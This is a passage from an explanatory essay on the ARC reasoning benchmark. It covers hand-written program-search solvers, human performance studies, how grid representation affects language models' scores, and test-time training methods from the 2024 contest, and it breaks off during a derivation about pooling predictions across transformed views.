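Icecuber did much better on the same sets, solving 209 of the 400 training puzzles (52%) and 160 of the 400 public evaluation puzzles (40%), but it scored only 20.6% on the hidden set.

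Wind had solved 100 of the public evaluation puzzles by hand while developing the language, which probably explains much of the gap. The hidden puzzles may also have been harder. Still, one would expect such a drop from Chollet's distinction between puzzles that are new to the program and puzzles that are new to its developer. *Formal Fields* (2020) reports that Wind also guessed what ideas the hidden puzzles might contain so that he could put them into the language, which means he did part of the generalising himself.

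Even the hidden-set score may be slightly inflated. Weights & Biases' *Thoughts on the ARC benchmark* criticises the contest for having no private leaderboard. All 100 hidden puzzles counted towards the public ranking, so teams could see how changes to their programs affected the score that would decide the contest.

According to *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023), a combination of the two best programs reached about 31%, still the record three years later. Wind wrote that he did not feel his solution brought AGI any closer.

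### ARGA: from cells to objects

*Graphs, Constraints, and Search for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (Xu, Khalil and Sanner, 2022) introduced a language whose operations act on objects. Its solver, ARGA, first turns the grid into a graph. Each node is an object with a colour and a size, and an edge joins two nodes if they have cells in the same row or column. The bar puzzle becomes a red node of size 3 and a grey node of size 5, joined by one edge.

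An operation in ARGA has two main parts:

- A **filter** selects nodes by their own colour or size, or by a neighbour's. ARGA can combine filters with "and", "or" and "not".
- A **transformation** changes the selected nodes, for example by recolouring them, rotating them or moving them until they hit another node.

With four basic filters and eleven transformations, ARGA can express the rule of the bar puzzle in one operation that selects the red nodes and moves them right until they hit something. Some rules need a value that changes from object to object. In one ARC puzzle, each grey object takes the colour of the single-cell object beside it, so ARGA looks up that neighbour's colour.

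The search always continues from the state whose grid is closest to the example outputs. ARGA also compares the example inputs with their outputs to rule out operations. If the grey objects never move, it skips every operation that would move them. This check reduced the average number of states it searched before finding a solution from 12,114 to 7,505.

Xu and colleagues compared ARGA with icecuber on 160 puzzles that they had selected because the rules involve objects:

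| | ARGA | Icecuber |
|---|---|---|
| Moving objects (31 puzzles) | 17 | 15 |
| Recolouring objects (62) | 23 | 28 |
| Adding to objects (67) | 17 | 21 |
| All (160) | 57 | 64 |
| Average states searched | 7,505 | 2,249,925 |
| Average time | 179 seconds | 77 seconds |

The averages cover only the puzzles that each program solved. ARGA searched about 300 times fewer states than icecuber but took longer, perhaps because Xu and colleagues wrote ARGA in Python and Wind wrote icecuber in C++, which is much faster.

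ARGA's programs were also less likely to fit the examples by accident. Across the moving and adding categories, ARGA matched all the examples in 38 puzzles and solved 34, while icecuber matched them in 56 and solved only 36.

Such a small language limits how many puzzles ARGA can solve. *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* ran ARGA on the full public sets, where it solved 49 training puzzles and only 10 evaluation puzzles.

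### What counts as an object?

The natural definition of an object is a group of touching cells with the same colour. It fails on an ARC puzzle that Xu and colleagues discuss, in which red columns move up until they hit a blue shape. Here is a smaller invented version, with a grey ceiling (5) and a red bar (2):

```
Input     Output
5 5 5     5 5 5
5 0 0     5 2 2
0 0 0     2 0 0
2 2 2     0 0 0
```

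If the red bar is one object, it moves up one row and stops because its left end has hit the ceiling. To get the output shown, the solver has to treat each column of the bar as a separate object that moves until it hits something. But in another puzzle the bar might have to stay in one piece, and then treating each column separately would give the wrong answer.

ARGA therefore builds several graphs of the same grid, each with its own definition of an object. The filters and transformations work on all of them, so a new definition doesn't require new operations. If one definition keeps leading to worse results, ARGA stops using it for a while.

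This only helps if the programmer's list includes the right definition. Cole and Osman (2025), in *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater*, argue that purely object-centred methods don't generalise, because the correct object depends on the task. Giving a solver the red bar as three columns therefore reveals part of the rule, which matters for later experiments that gave ARGA's objects to GPT-4.

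### How people solve the puzzles

In *Fast and flexible*, Johnson, Vong and colleagues (2021) gave 95 people online ten puzzles each, drawn from a set of 40 training puzzles with outputs no larger than 15 by 15 cells. Participants had three attempts per puzzle, and their average success rate was 83.8%. Icecuber solved 57.5% of the same 40 puzzles.

The participants drew their answers in an editor that recorded every action. In one puzzle, they had to line up a red and a yellow object with a blue one. People took different routes to the answer, but many passed through the same intermediate grids, with one object finished and the next not yet started. The editor had tools for copying a selection and filling a connected area, which may have encouraged people to work on one object at a time.

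The mistakes are harder to attribute to the tools. People's wrong answers to this puzzle usually had the right shapes and colours but were misaligned in only one direction. Icecuber's included badly stretched shapes and one that seemed to wrap around the edge of the grid.

People also struggled with different rules than the solvers did. Puzzles involving rotations, reflections or logic were among the hardest for people, although a half-turn is a single operation in icecuber's language. Johnson and colleagues found that puzzles with longer written descriptions had lower success rates (a correlation of −0.50). A rule's length may therefore matter for people too, but measured in a language with different basic operations from icecuber's.

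That language seems to be large. Participants wrote about a "tail", a "flower" and a "vessel", and Johnson and colleagues suggest that people use everyday concepts as well as core knowledge to form rules. But participants wrote these descriptions after drawing an answer, so the words may partly reflect how people explain a rule rather than how they found it.

### Rules in plain English

Acquaviva, Pu and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating Natural Programs to Humans and Machines*, tested whether people could convey an ARC rule in words alone. In their study, known as LARC, one participant saw a puzzle's examples and wrote instructions. Another saw only the instructions and a new input grid, and had to draw the output. For 354 of 400 puzzles, at least one set of instructions worked. This is a best-case figure, since individual attempts to follow the instructions succeeded only about half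 the time.

About half of the phrases that Acquaviva and colleagues analysed referred to objects, and three quarters of those described the objects' positions relative to each other. Much of the remaining text would be useless to an ordinary program, because writers told the reader what kind of thing to look for, or what a correct result should look like, about as often as they gave an actual step.

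Acquaviva and colleagues then wrote a rule language of 103 operations, based loosely on the concepts in the instructions, and tested a program search on 183 puzzles for which people had written successful instructions. The search solved 18 from the examples alone. The best version, which also used the instructions, solved 22. No version solved more than one from the instructions alone.

People had solved all 183 of those puzzles from the instructions, so the instructions contained enough information. One obstacle was that the solver could not identify the relevant operations. With 103 operations, there are about 11.6 billion five-step programs, but narrowing the choice to the ten relevant operations would leave only 100,000. The phrases that help a human reader know what to look for may do this narrowing. Acquaviva and colleagues also kept having to add operations, and even with 103 they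 could not guarantee that the language covered all the puzzles.

### How well do people do on the whole corpus?

The largest human study of ARC-AGI-1 came later. LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024), in *H-ARC*, tested 1,729 people on all 800 public puzzles. Most participants got five puzzles, and each puzzle went to about ten people or slightly more. The average success rates were:

| Attempts allowed | Training set | Public evaluation set |
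|---|---|---|
| One | 59.9% | 47.8% |
| Two | 72.6% | 60.2% |
| Three | 76.2% | 64.2% |

These averages are uncertain because many people dropped out, including about a quarter of those who worked on the evaluation set. The three-attempt average for that set could be from 55.9% to 68.9%, depending on how the missing attempts would have gone. The averages also depend on motivation. LeGris and colleagues describe them as what a paid online worker typically achieves at that rate of pay, and 16.7% of the evaluation group solved none of their puzzles.

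On the other hand, 790 of the 800 puzzles were solved by at least one person. This is good evidence that people can solve nearly all of ARC-AGI-1, but it combines the successes of many people and doesn't measure how well any one person does. A claim that a machine has reached "human level" could refer to either figure, and the two are very far apart.

It is still unclear why the evaluation puzzles are harder. Their output grids are larger on average, but grid size had almost no relation to human success within the evaluation set. People spent longer thinking about these puzzles, so LeGris and colleagues suspected that the rules are harder to find or carry out.

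People gained a lot from a second attempt, even though they learned only that the first answer was wrong. On the evaluation set, their success rate rose by about 26% in relative terms, compared with 7% and 9% for two solvers that used language models. Some of the human gain must come from fixing careless drawing errors, but the gain is also consistent with people being able to drop one rule, or one way of dividing up the grid, and try another.

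### AlexNot and hand-written solvers today

Researchers were still building hand-written solvers in 2026. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, presented AlexNot, which contains no neural network. It searches for programs that describe the examples as compactly as possible, using an evolutionary method guided by hand-written pattern detectors for core knowledge.

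AlexNot scored 13.33% on the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-2. This is respectable because the designers of ARC-AGI-2 had removed puzzles that brute-force search could solve. Each puzzle took 30 seconds of processor time and cost $0.000035. ARC Prize (2025) reports that the winner of that year's contest scored 24% on the private set at $0.20 per puzzle, over 5,000 times the cost.

Case and Danger put AlexNot's result on a par with the top three private-set scores from 2025, but this comparison is too generous because developers can study the public puzzles. Icecuber's score on hidden puzzles was about half its score on the public evaluation puzzles.

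Their stronger evidence is that AlexNot combined with NVARC, the neural network that won in 2025, reached 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. NVARC's 24% and the combined 31.53% may come from different hidden puzzles, so the difference doesn't measure AlexNot's contribution exactly. Still, the two systems plausibly complement each other. *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* found that DreamCoder and GPT-4 complemented each other too, since they solved 70 and 85 training puzzles separately and 129 together.

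## 2023 to 2024: Language models reading grids as text

A language model can attempt a task without anyone writing operations for it in advance. A user gives it the example grids and the test input as text, and it continues the text with an output grid. In principle, this avoids having to guess which operations the tasks will need, a problem that limited icecuber and ARGA. The first scores were still close to zero, partly for a fairly trivial reason.

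BIG-Bench, a large public collection of tests for language models, included ARC with its grids written as unbroken strings of digits. Mirchandani, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as General Pattern Machines*, identified the tokeniser as a problem because it often merged neighbouring cells into single tokens. When they gave each cell its own token, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 solved 85 of the 800 public puzzles.

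They then replaced the ten digits with ten tokens drawn at random from the model's vocabulary. The model still solved 44 puzzles on average, so a good part of its ability didn't depend on digits or on having memorised the puzzles in their usual form. The drop from 85 is harder to interpret, because random tokens would stop a model from recognising ARC puzzles it had seen in training, but they are also a strange way to write a grid.

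### GPT-4 on 50 easy puzzles

Xu and colleagues made the first detailed case that representing grids as text limited language models' performance. Three of the five researchers had built ARGA, the solver that searches for rules about objects. The team tested GPT-4 on 50 puzzles that ARGA could solve, reasoning that any puzzle a simple search could solve should be easy.

GPT-4 solved 5 of 50 tasks when the grids were digits with no separators, and 12 when they were colour words separated by commas. Adding two worked examples with step-by-step reasoning raised these scores to 9 and 13. GPT-4 solved no more than 13 tasks with any text version of the grids.

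Xu and colleagues also found that, of GPT-4's 13 correct answers, three came with a correct explanation, three with an incorrect one, and seven with none.

Their diagnosis was that GPT-4 lost track of objects whose cells fell on different lines of text. To check this, they generated horizontal and vertical versions of three kinds of puzzle, identical except for a quarter turn. They tried both versions as text grids and then as lists of objects that ARGA had extracted. The table gives GPT-4's solutions out of 50:

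| Puzzle type | Text, horizontal | Text, vertical | Objects, horizontal | Objects, vertical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill | 46 | 1 | 48 | 49 |
| Move | 12 | 0 | 21 | 20 |
| Pile | 32 | 0 | 42 | 37 |

The drop from 46 to 1 is the best evidence in the paper, because the text conditions gave GPT-4 no help with the rule. A model that didn't understand filling would have failed both horizontally and vertically. But GPT-4 also had to write its vertical answers line by line, so the test doesn't separate trouble reading the grid from trouble writing it.

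On the Move puzzles, object lists removed the effect of orientation, but GPT-4 still failed about 30 of the 50 puzzles in each direction. Something other than layout was causing those failures.

### Puzzles with only one row

If the trouble comes from objects split across lines, it should disappear when there is only one line. Xu and colleagues built 1D-ARC for this purpose, with 18 types of puzzle and 50 puzzles of each type, all in a single row. One type, "Move Dynamic", is close to a flattened version of the bar and the wall:

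```
Input:   0 2 2 2 0 0 5
Output:  0 0 0 2 2 2 5
```

GPT-4 solved 11 of these 50. Over all 18 types it solved 374 of 900, or 42%, compared with 26% on the two-dimensional set. The one-row puzzles are also simpler in other ways, so the improvement isn't due only to keeping objects together. Splitting also can't explain why GPT-4 still failed 58% of the one-row puzzles.

Object lists then doubled the score, to 757 of 900:

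| Type of one-row puzzle (50 each) | Text | Objects |
|---|---|---|
| Move one cell | 33 | 50 |
| Move three cells | 12 | 49 |
| Move until contact | 11 | 37 |
| Recolour by size | 14 | 40 |
| Recolour by odd or even size | 16 | 13 |
| Mirror | 10 | 13 |

No object in these puzzles was ever split, so the lists must have helped in some other way, most likely by reducing the counting GPT-4 had to do. In the text version of the row above, GPT-4 has to work out that there are three 2s and that the 5 is in the seventh place. An object list already contains the size, 3, and the position, 7, so the bar's new starting place is 7 − 3 = 4. Similarly, moving something three cells becomes adding three to a number, and GPT-4's result on that task rose from 12 to 49.

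The lists helped little on tasks that required more than counting. Even with the sizes listed, the solver has to notice that odd and even sizes get different colours, and GPT-4 did no better at this than it did without the lists.

### What ARGA contributed

On the original 50 puzzles, object lists raised GPT-4's best score from 13 to 23. The best format was JSON, a common way of writing data with labelled fields. Adding the relations between objects usually lowered the score, which Xu and colleagues attributed to too much information. GPT-4's explanations also improved, and 20 of the 23 correct answers now came with a correct explanation.

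Xu and colleagues marked the explanations fairly generously. In one puzzle the object moves down one cell. GPT-4 described this as a move down when given the text grid and as a move to the right when given the object list, and they accepted both. In the second case it had probably treated a row number as a horizontal coordinate, which would make its arithmetic correct even though it named the wrong direction.

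ARGA did more than make the grids easier for GPT-4 to read. For each puzzle, Xu and colleagues used whichever of ARGA's definitions of an object the program rated best for finding the solution. That choice can reveal part of the rule, as it would for the red bar that moves up in three separate columns. The near doubling is often taken to show that GPT-4 could reason about ARC once it could perceive the grids, but some of the gain may have come from these hints.

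With ARGA, GPT-4 also never had to write out a grid, because an answer counted as correct if it gave the right list of output objects. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the score measures ARGA and the language model together.

The choice of puzzles also favours the tool, because ARGA had solved all 50, so each has a rule that fits ARGA's objects. On the full training set of 400 puzzles, object lists raised the number GPT-4 solved from 81 to only 97. If those totals include the same 13 selected puzzles solved without the lists and 23 solved with them, the lists added ten solutions among the 50 and six among the other 350.

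That small gain means that the result on the 50 puzzles isn't representative of ARC as a whole. Objects may still matter in the remaining puzzles, because ARGA may have supplied the wrong ones. Prompts may matter as much. *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* reports that GPT-4 solved 59 of the same 400 puzzles with one guess, 22 fewer than Xu and colleagues got from plain text, although part of the difference comes from skipping puzzles that were too long.

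*CodeIt* (2024) uses a coordinate list that gives the solver fewer hints than ARGA's. It lists all the cells of each colour, so the solver still has to decide which cells belong together. Pictures might avoid such hints altogether, but GPT-4's image version solved only 2 of the 50 puzzles, and *Think Visually, Reason Textually* later found that newer models also did worse with images.

### Reading by rows and by columns

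A simpler remedy is to present the puzzle in more than one orientation. *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* gave each model the original puzzle, a version with rows and columns swapped, and a version rotated by 90 degrees.

GPT-4's score rose from 59 to 85 of the 400 training puzzles, and from 15 to 32 of the 400 evaluation puzzles. The score of Meta's LLaMA-65B on the training set rose from 18 to 37.

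But the higher scores come from three guesses and the lower ones from only one. Three guesses at the original puzzle would also have raised the score, and there was no such comparison. The rotated pairs of Xu and colleagues make it very plausible that direction contributed to the increase, but how much it contributed relative to the extra guesses is unknown.

### "Perception, not reasoning"

In December 2024, Mikel Bober-Irizar, one of the researchers behind the row and column experiment, made the broader claim in *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI*, published under the name anokas. He argued that the size of a puzzle largely determined whether a language model could solve it. OpenAI had just announced that its o3 model solved 366 of 400 public puzzles, so the low scores of GPT-4 and its contemporaries were already out of date, and models have improved a great deal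 since then.

Bober-Irizar measured size as the total number of cells in a puzzle's example grids. The bar puzzle with three examples would have 210. Models before o3 did well on the smallest puzzles and struggled above 512 cells. For o3 the limit seemed to be nearer 4,096.

To check whether bigger puzzles have harder rules, he used the H-ARC data on how often people solved each puzzle. Human success did not depend on grid size. o3 did better than the average participant on small puzzles and worse on the largest ones.

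Human success is a reasonable but imperfect proxy for the difficulty of a rule. People can see twenty objects at a glance and apply the rule to each with little extra thought. A program or language model may have to work through them one at a time, so a large grid can require more reasoning steps even if the rule is no harder to discover.

Lei, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2025) also found lower accuracy on larger grids. In *From Reasoning to Generalization*, they asked o3-mini, a smaller relative of o3, to write programs for the public evaluation puzzles. It solved 73.7% of the puzzles whose grids averaged 25 cells or fewer, 24.8% of those averaging between 100 and 225, and 3 of the 62 averaging more than 400.

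### The threshold effect

Most ARC puzzles are of similar size, clustered around 1,024 cells by Bober-Irizar's count. This can make progress look more sudden than it is.

Suppose that 20 of 100 puzzles have fewer than 512 cells, 70 have between 512 and 4,096, and 10 have more. Two models are equally good at finding rules, and each solves 80% of the puzzles whose grids it can handle. If one can handle up to 512 cells and the other up to 4,096, they score 16% and 72%. Anyone who took the scores as a measure of reasoning would wrongly conclude that the second model reasons much better.

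Bober-Irizar concluded from this that ARC may have understated how well earlier models could reason and overstated how much better o3 was. He rightly hedges both conclusions in his post, because o3 could have improved at handling grids and at reasoning together.

### Doubling the grid

Bober-Irizar doubled every row and column of some puzzles to vary their size without changing the rule. He tested o1-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024 that reasons at length before answering. Of 39 puzzles that it solved at normal size, it solved only 8 when they were enlarged.

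In the bar puzzle, the 5-by-7 grid becomes 10 by 14. The bar is now six cells high and two wide, but it still moves right until it touches the wall. With one token per cell and one per line end, the input grows from 40 tokens to 150.

Some drop would have occurred even without the enlargement, since a model doesn't always give the same answer twice. Bober-Irizar began with 57 puzzles that o1-mini had solved in ARC Prize's tests, and the model solved 39 of them, about two thirds, again on the first try. At that rate, it would be expected to solve at least 26 or so of the 39 a third time at normal size. It solved only eight when they were enlarged, so the enlargement almost certainly hurt its performance.

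It is less clear why enlarging the grids lowered accuracy. The enlarged answer has four times as many cells, and a single wrong cell makes the whole answer wrong. If a model applies the right rule but has an independent 1% chance of getting each cell wrong, it gets a 35-cell answer right 70% of the time and a 140-cell answer right 24% of the time. Longer answers alone could therefore cause much of the drop, even if the model read the enlarged input just as well.

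Bober-Irizar noticed this kind of failure in o3, which sometimes had the right idea but skipped a row or produced a grid of the wrong size. He describes ARC as a test of "grid perception and transformation" for language models. That description is more accurate than his title, because writing a long grid without mistakes isn't perception in the ordinary sense.

The test also used only one model and 39 puzzles, all manageable for o1-mini. Bober-Irizar wanted to use o1 or o3, but o1 was too expensive and he had no access to o3. Doubling can also change a rule slightly, since "draw a line one cell thick" becomes "draw a line two cells thick".

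### Can the models read the cells?

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLMs' Fluid Intelligence Deficiency*, tested reading more directly. They built 600 puzzles, each with one simple operation such as moving a shape or changing its colour. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, solved 98% of the colour puzzles and 13% of the movement puzzles.

They then asked GPT-4o about the test grids from the moving puzzles. It gave the grid's size correctly every time, located the corners of the shape in 91% of cases, and swapped the rows and columns correctly in 91%, which shows that it could read the digits.

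Yet the format still mattered a great deal. When Wu and colleagues described the same grids in English, using coordinates, GPT-4o's score on the movement puzzles rose from 13% to 53%. Smaller grids raised it to 28%. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model has trouble building an overall picture of the puzzle from the digits, rather than understanding the digits themselves.

On one type of puzzle, where the solver fills the inside of a closed shape, the English version lowered GPT-4o's score from 96% to 72%. Coordinates make movement easy to calculate, but they probably make it harder to notice which cells lie inside a boundary. A format that helps with one rule can make another harder to see, so there may be no neutral format for observing a model's "real" reasoning.

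Wu and colleagues also found that GPT-4o had more trouble writing a mirror image to the left of a shape than to the right. It succeeded 28% of the time when the image belonged on the right and 13% of the time when it belonged on the left. GPT-4o produces a grid from left to right, so an image on the left has to be written before the original shape.

### Supplying core knowledge

If objects help, perhaps the rest of Chollet's core knowledge would help more. Lei and colleagues supplied it in stages:

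1. They described the grid as a set of objects, using standard image-processing methods.
2. They added the objects' shapes, sizes, symmetries, counts and relations.
3. They had the model choose from ten kinds of action, such as movement or recolouring, and work out the details.

After each stage the model could write up to four programs. It went on to the next stage only if none of them fitted the examples.

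| Model | Without core knowledge | With core knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 30.75% | 35.00% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 16.75% | 21.75% |
| QwQ-32B | 14.25% | 21.00% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 7.75% | 12.75% |

These gains are much smaller than the near doubling that Xu and colleagues reported, but they come from the full set of 400 evaluation puzzles, not a selection suited to the tool. For o3-mini, the object descriptions alone made little difference. Most of its improvement came with the later stages, which supply more of the reasoning.

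Even these gains may be slightly overstated. Lei and colleagues say that both versions had 12 attempts, but their algorithm tries several ways of dividing a grid into objects and allows 12 attempts for each, so the version with core knowledge may have had more. The version without it had stopped improving by about its eighth attempt, however, so extra attempts might not have helped it much.

On puzzles whose grids averaged more than 400 cells, core knowledge made no difference to o3-mini's performance. A large grid breaks up into many objects or very large ones, so the list of objects is also long and confusing.

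### Eight thousand programs per puzzle

In June 2024, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, got much better results from GPT-4o by having it write about 8,000 Python programs for each puzzle. *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (Greenblatt, 2024) describes how he ran the programs on the examples, kept those that fitted, and took a vote among their answers. This solved 50% of a sample of 100 public evaluation puzzles, with three guesses allowed for each.

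Greenblatt changed the representation in several ways at once. GPT-4o received every grid as an image and as text. Where the input and output had the same size, he added more text:

- each cell's colour with a spreadsheet-style label such as B3;
- lists of the connected shapes and the cells they occupied;
- the same shapes shifted to a common corner, so that the model could compare them;
- in some prompts, a list of the cells that changed between input and output.

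GPT-4o had to represent its answer as a Python program stating the rule, rather than as a grid. The computer then ran the program to draw the grid without copying errors.

Greenblatt reports how the score grew:

| Method | Programs per puzzle | Score |
|---|---|---|
| First prompt, with an image and a plain text grid | 1,024 | 25% |
| Best prompt, with the richer text | 1,024 | 30% |
| Best prompt | 2,048 | 34% |
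| Four prompts combined | 5,120 | 37% |
| The same, plus revised programs | about 8,000 | 50% |

With the same number of sampled programs, the better prompts raised the score by five percentage points, or five puzzles. The worked examples in the prompts changed along with the grid formats, so the gain can't be attributed to representation alone. The effect looks larger when measured in computation. Greenblatt estimates that the first prompt would have needed about 43,000 programs to reach 37%, roughly ten times as many as the best prompt.

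Each doubling of the number of sampled programs raised the score by about three points. Revision added another 13. For each puzzle, Greenblatt picked the 12 most promising programs, showed GPT-4o the grid each one produced and how it differed from the correct output, and asked for corrections. He estimates that reaching 50% without revision would have taken 100,000 programs, even with the best prompt.

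GPT-4o's training data may have included the public puzzles. Greenblatt thought this was unlikely to matter much, and later results on the semi-private set supported his view. ARC Prize reports a score of 43% for the method, using 2,048 programs per puzzle.

Greenblatt spent six days on the project. He told readers on Redwood Research's blog that a high fraction of his time went into prompts and the representation of the grids. One reader asked why GPT-4o should get credit for Greenblatt's cleverness in making the puzzles easier. He answered that some of the credit was his and some was the model's, and compared the work to teaching and to building tools that help a blind person see.

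By Chollet's measure, much of that help counts as prior knowledge supplied by a developer. But it was general help with grids and programming, so GPT-4o still had to propose the rule for each puzzle. A few thousand random Python programs would almost certainly not have contained that rule.

### A defect of the test or of the models?

Bober-Irizar asked this question and left it open. He repeats the analogy that giving a language model a flat grid is like asking people to reason in four dimensions. Few people would call a four-dimensional puzzle a fair test of human intelligence. But he also thinks it reasonable to expect a truly general system to handle long grids.

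Chollet explained the low scores differently. In a 2024 interview that Greenblatt quotes, Chollet says the puzzles are simple and that language models fail because ARC was "designed with this intent to resist memorization". On this view, GPT-4 scored low mainly because it could not work out a new rule, and its trouble with grids was secondary.

Novelty alone does not predict the results of the rotation test, because a horizontal Fill puzzle and its vertical version are equally new, yet GPT-4 solved 46 of one kind and 1 of the other. A defender of Chollet could reply that a system without general abilities would behave this way, succeeding only where the text resembles familiar patterns. Wu and colleagues interpreted their own results similarly. They found that GPT-4o's success depended on superficial features such as grid size and the direction of movement, and took this as a sign of pattern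 recognition rather than reasoning.

The same facts therefore support both sides, but not the strongest version of either. A score that can rise from 13% to 53% when someone rewrites the grids in English is a poor measure of what a model can reason about. But the claim that the difficulty lies in representation and not reasoning goes too far. Even when GPT-4 was given one-dimensional puzzles as lists of objects, it couldn't find a rule about odd and even sizes, and o3-mini still failed about two thirds of the evaluation puzzles when supplied with core knowledge.

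Greenblatt thought GPT-4o had both problems. He called its vision "terrible on grids" because it could not reliably read the colours in images larger than 12 by 12 cells. He also called the model "very dumb", and expected that a smart person given only the text would do substantially better by spending a long time on each puzzle. He offers no data for this, but the comparison is a useful way to separate the effect of the format from the model's own limitations. Any difficulty such a person still had would be due to the format, and the rest of the gap would be due to the model.

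Greenblatt was mainly interested in progress towards AI that could massively accelerate research and development. He thought ARC would measure this progress better if it used text-based problems, or at least included some, because such AI doesn't need good vision. Text-based problems would suit language models, but they would conflict with Chollet's rule that ARC puzzles must not require language.

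## 2024: Training on the puzzle itself, and OpenAI's o3

Greenblatt had GPT-4o write thousands of programs for each puzzle without changing its weights. Test-time training updates a model's weights using the puzzle's own examples before the model answers.

Jack Cole and Mohamed Osman were using the method on ARC by 2023. It came to dominate the ARC Prize 2024 contest, in which the best score on the private set rose from 33% to 55.5%. According to *ARC Prize 2024*, no system that predicted output grids directly with fixed weights had scored above 11%.

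Later systems have beaten these scores. The survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports a best result of 90.5% on ARC-AGI-1 by March 2026. The 2024 methods are still useful evidence because several teams published their code and tested the parts separately, which companies rarely do for commercial models.

### How test-time training works

Three examples are far too few to train a language model on in the usual way, so the method has to multiply them. Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, do it roughly like this:

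1. **Leave one example out.** If the puzzle of the bar and the wall has three examples, the model gets two of them and has to predict the output of the third, which is already known. This gives three small training tasks, or six if the two remaining examples can come in either order.
2. **Transform the tasks.** The program rotates, reflects or recolours all the grids of a task in the same way. In a quarter-turned copy the wall is a floor and the bar falls onto it, so the task is still consistent. Akyürek and colleagues keep at most 250 tasks per puzzle.
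3. **Update the weights.** The model goes through the tasks twice, and training makes the correct outputs more probable. The changes go into an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and each puzzle gets its own.
4. **Predict.** The model now answers the real test input several times, from the original puzzle and from rotated and reflected versions.
5. **Undo the transformations**, so that all the predicted grids have the same orientation again.
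6. **Vote.** The most frequent answers within each transformation go forward to a final vote, and the top two become the two permitted guesses.

Akyürek and colleagues tested the parts on 80 public evaluation puzzles, using a small one-billion-weight model they had already trained on artificial ARC-like puzzles.

| Version | Puzzles solved, of 80 |
|---|---|
| Full method | 29 |
| No training on the other examples' outputs | 26 |
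| One adapter shared by all puzzles | 22 |
| Single input-output pairs instead of leave-one-out tasks | 18 |
| No transformed copies in training | 13 |
| No test-time training | 5 |

(The paper gives some of these figures as percentages, but the losses it reports only add up if 29 is a number of puzzles.)

The shared adapter's weaker result is evidence that the model adapts to the individual puzzle. A shared adapter also learns what ARC grids look like, so it should have done about as well as separate adapters if only familiarity with the format mattered.

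The model solved 16 fewer puzzles without the transformed copies, a larger drop than from any other change to the training. This could mean that the model needs to be trained on a puzzle in several orientations, or just that it needs more training tasks than three examples can supply. None of these tests replaced the transformed copies with an equal number of other tasks, so the results can't distinguish between the two explanations. Akyürek and colleagues also chose their training settings on the same 80 puzzles, which may slightly inflate the full method's score.

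On all 400 public evaluation puzzles, a larger model went from 18.3% to 47.1%. That increase includes the voting as well as the training.

Some evidence from outside ARC suggests that test-time training can help even when the model doesn't see the task from different views, such as rotations or reflections. BIG-Bench Hard is a set of 27 mostly verbal tasks, which can't be rotated or reflected. A model's average accuracy on them was 50.5% when it was given ten examples per task in the prompt, and 57.8% when it was trained on the same examples at test time.

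### The ARChitects' search

Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann, who called their team the ARChitects, won the 2024 contest with 53.5% on the private set. Cole's team, MindsAI, scored higher, at 55.5%, but chose not to publish its code, so it could not win a prize. Entries had to work through 100 puzzles in under 12 hours on a single graphics processor, without internet access.

The ARChitects' reduced vocabulary of 64 tokens consists of the ten digits, a line end, markers for inputs and outputs, three control tokens and 48 letters. The letters have no meaning and come before the first example. Franzen and colleagues were surprised to find that including them slightly improved the results, perhaps because the model uses the extra tokens for additional computation. The small vocabulary is the most purely representational change in their system, but they did not test it by itself, so its contribution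 is unknown.

After test-time training, the system searches for candidate answers. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole grid is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Ordinary sampling picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, so it can produce the same grid many times and miss another good one. The ARChitects' program instead follows every continuation until its probability falls below a threshold, which they set at 9%. Since probabilities add up to 1, at most 11 complete grids can meet this threshold for any one version of a puzzle.

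The bar puzzle's output takes 40 tokens, so a grid passes only if the model gives its tokens an average probability of at least about 94%. For a grid of 400 tokens, the average would have to be at least 99.4%. Large grids are therefore harder for this search, even when the rule is equally clear.

The program runs the search on 16 transformed versions of each puzzle. For 76% of the public evaluation puzzles, the correct answer was among the candidates it found, which averaged 9.3 per puzzle. Lowering the threshold to 0.5% raised this share to 83.5% but left about 85 candidates to choose from. The final score rose by only 0.2 percentage points, because the system's main problem by then was recognising the correct answer among the candidates.

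### Scoring an answer under many views

To choose among the candidates, the program transforms each one and the puzzle together in 16 ways. It computes the probability the model assigns to the candidate in each version, then multiplies the 16 probabilities.

As an invented example with four views, suppose the test grid of the bar puzzle has a gap of five cells. In one candidate answer, the bar moves all the way to the wall. In the other, it moves four cells, as in the first example, and stops one cell short.

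| View of the puzzle | Bar reaches the wall | Bar stops one cell short |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Quarter turn | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Mirror image | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Other colours | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Highest | 0.40 | **0.65** |
| Average | 0.325 | **0.355** |
| Product | **0.0108** | 0.0018 |

The wrong answer has the highest single probability and the higher average. But the model gives it a very low probability after a quarter turn, and that alone makes its product about six times smaller.

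The answers from the different views should agree, since every view shows the same puzzle. They differ partly because a language model writes a grid from the top left and must choose the first cells before it has produced the rest. It can't undo an early mistake, and it may give high probability to later tokens that continue the mistake. Rotating the puzzle changes which cells come first.

Franzen and colleagues compared four ways of combining the same probabilities for the same candidates. Choosing candidates by their highest probability gave 63.5%, by their average 66.6%, by their lowest 68.8% and by the product 71.6%.

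They also explain the result with a known theorem about pooling predictions. Take the geometric mean of the views' probabilities for each possible answer, and divide by the total, Z, so that the results add up to 1. Then:

```
error of the pooled prediction = average error of the single views + log Z
```

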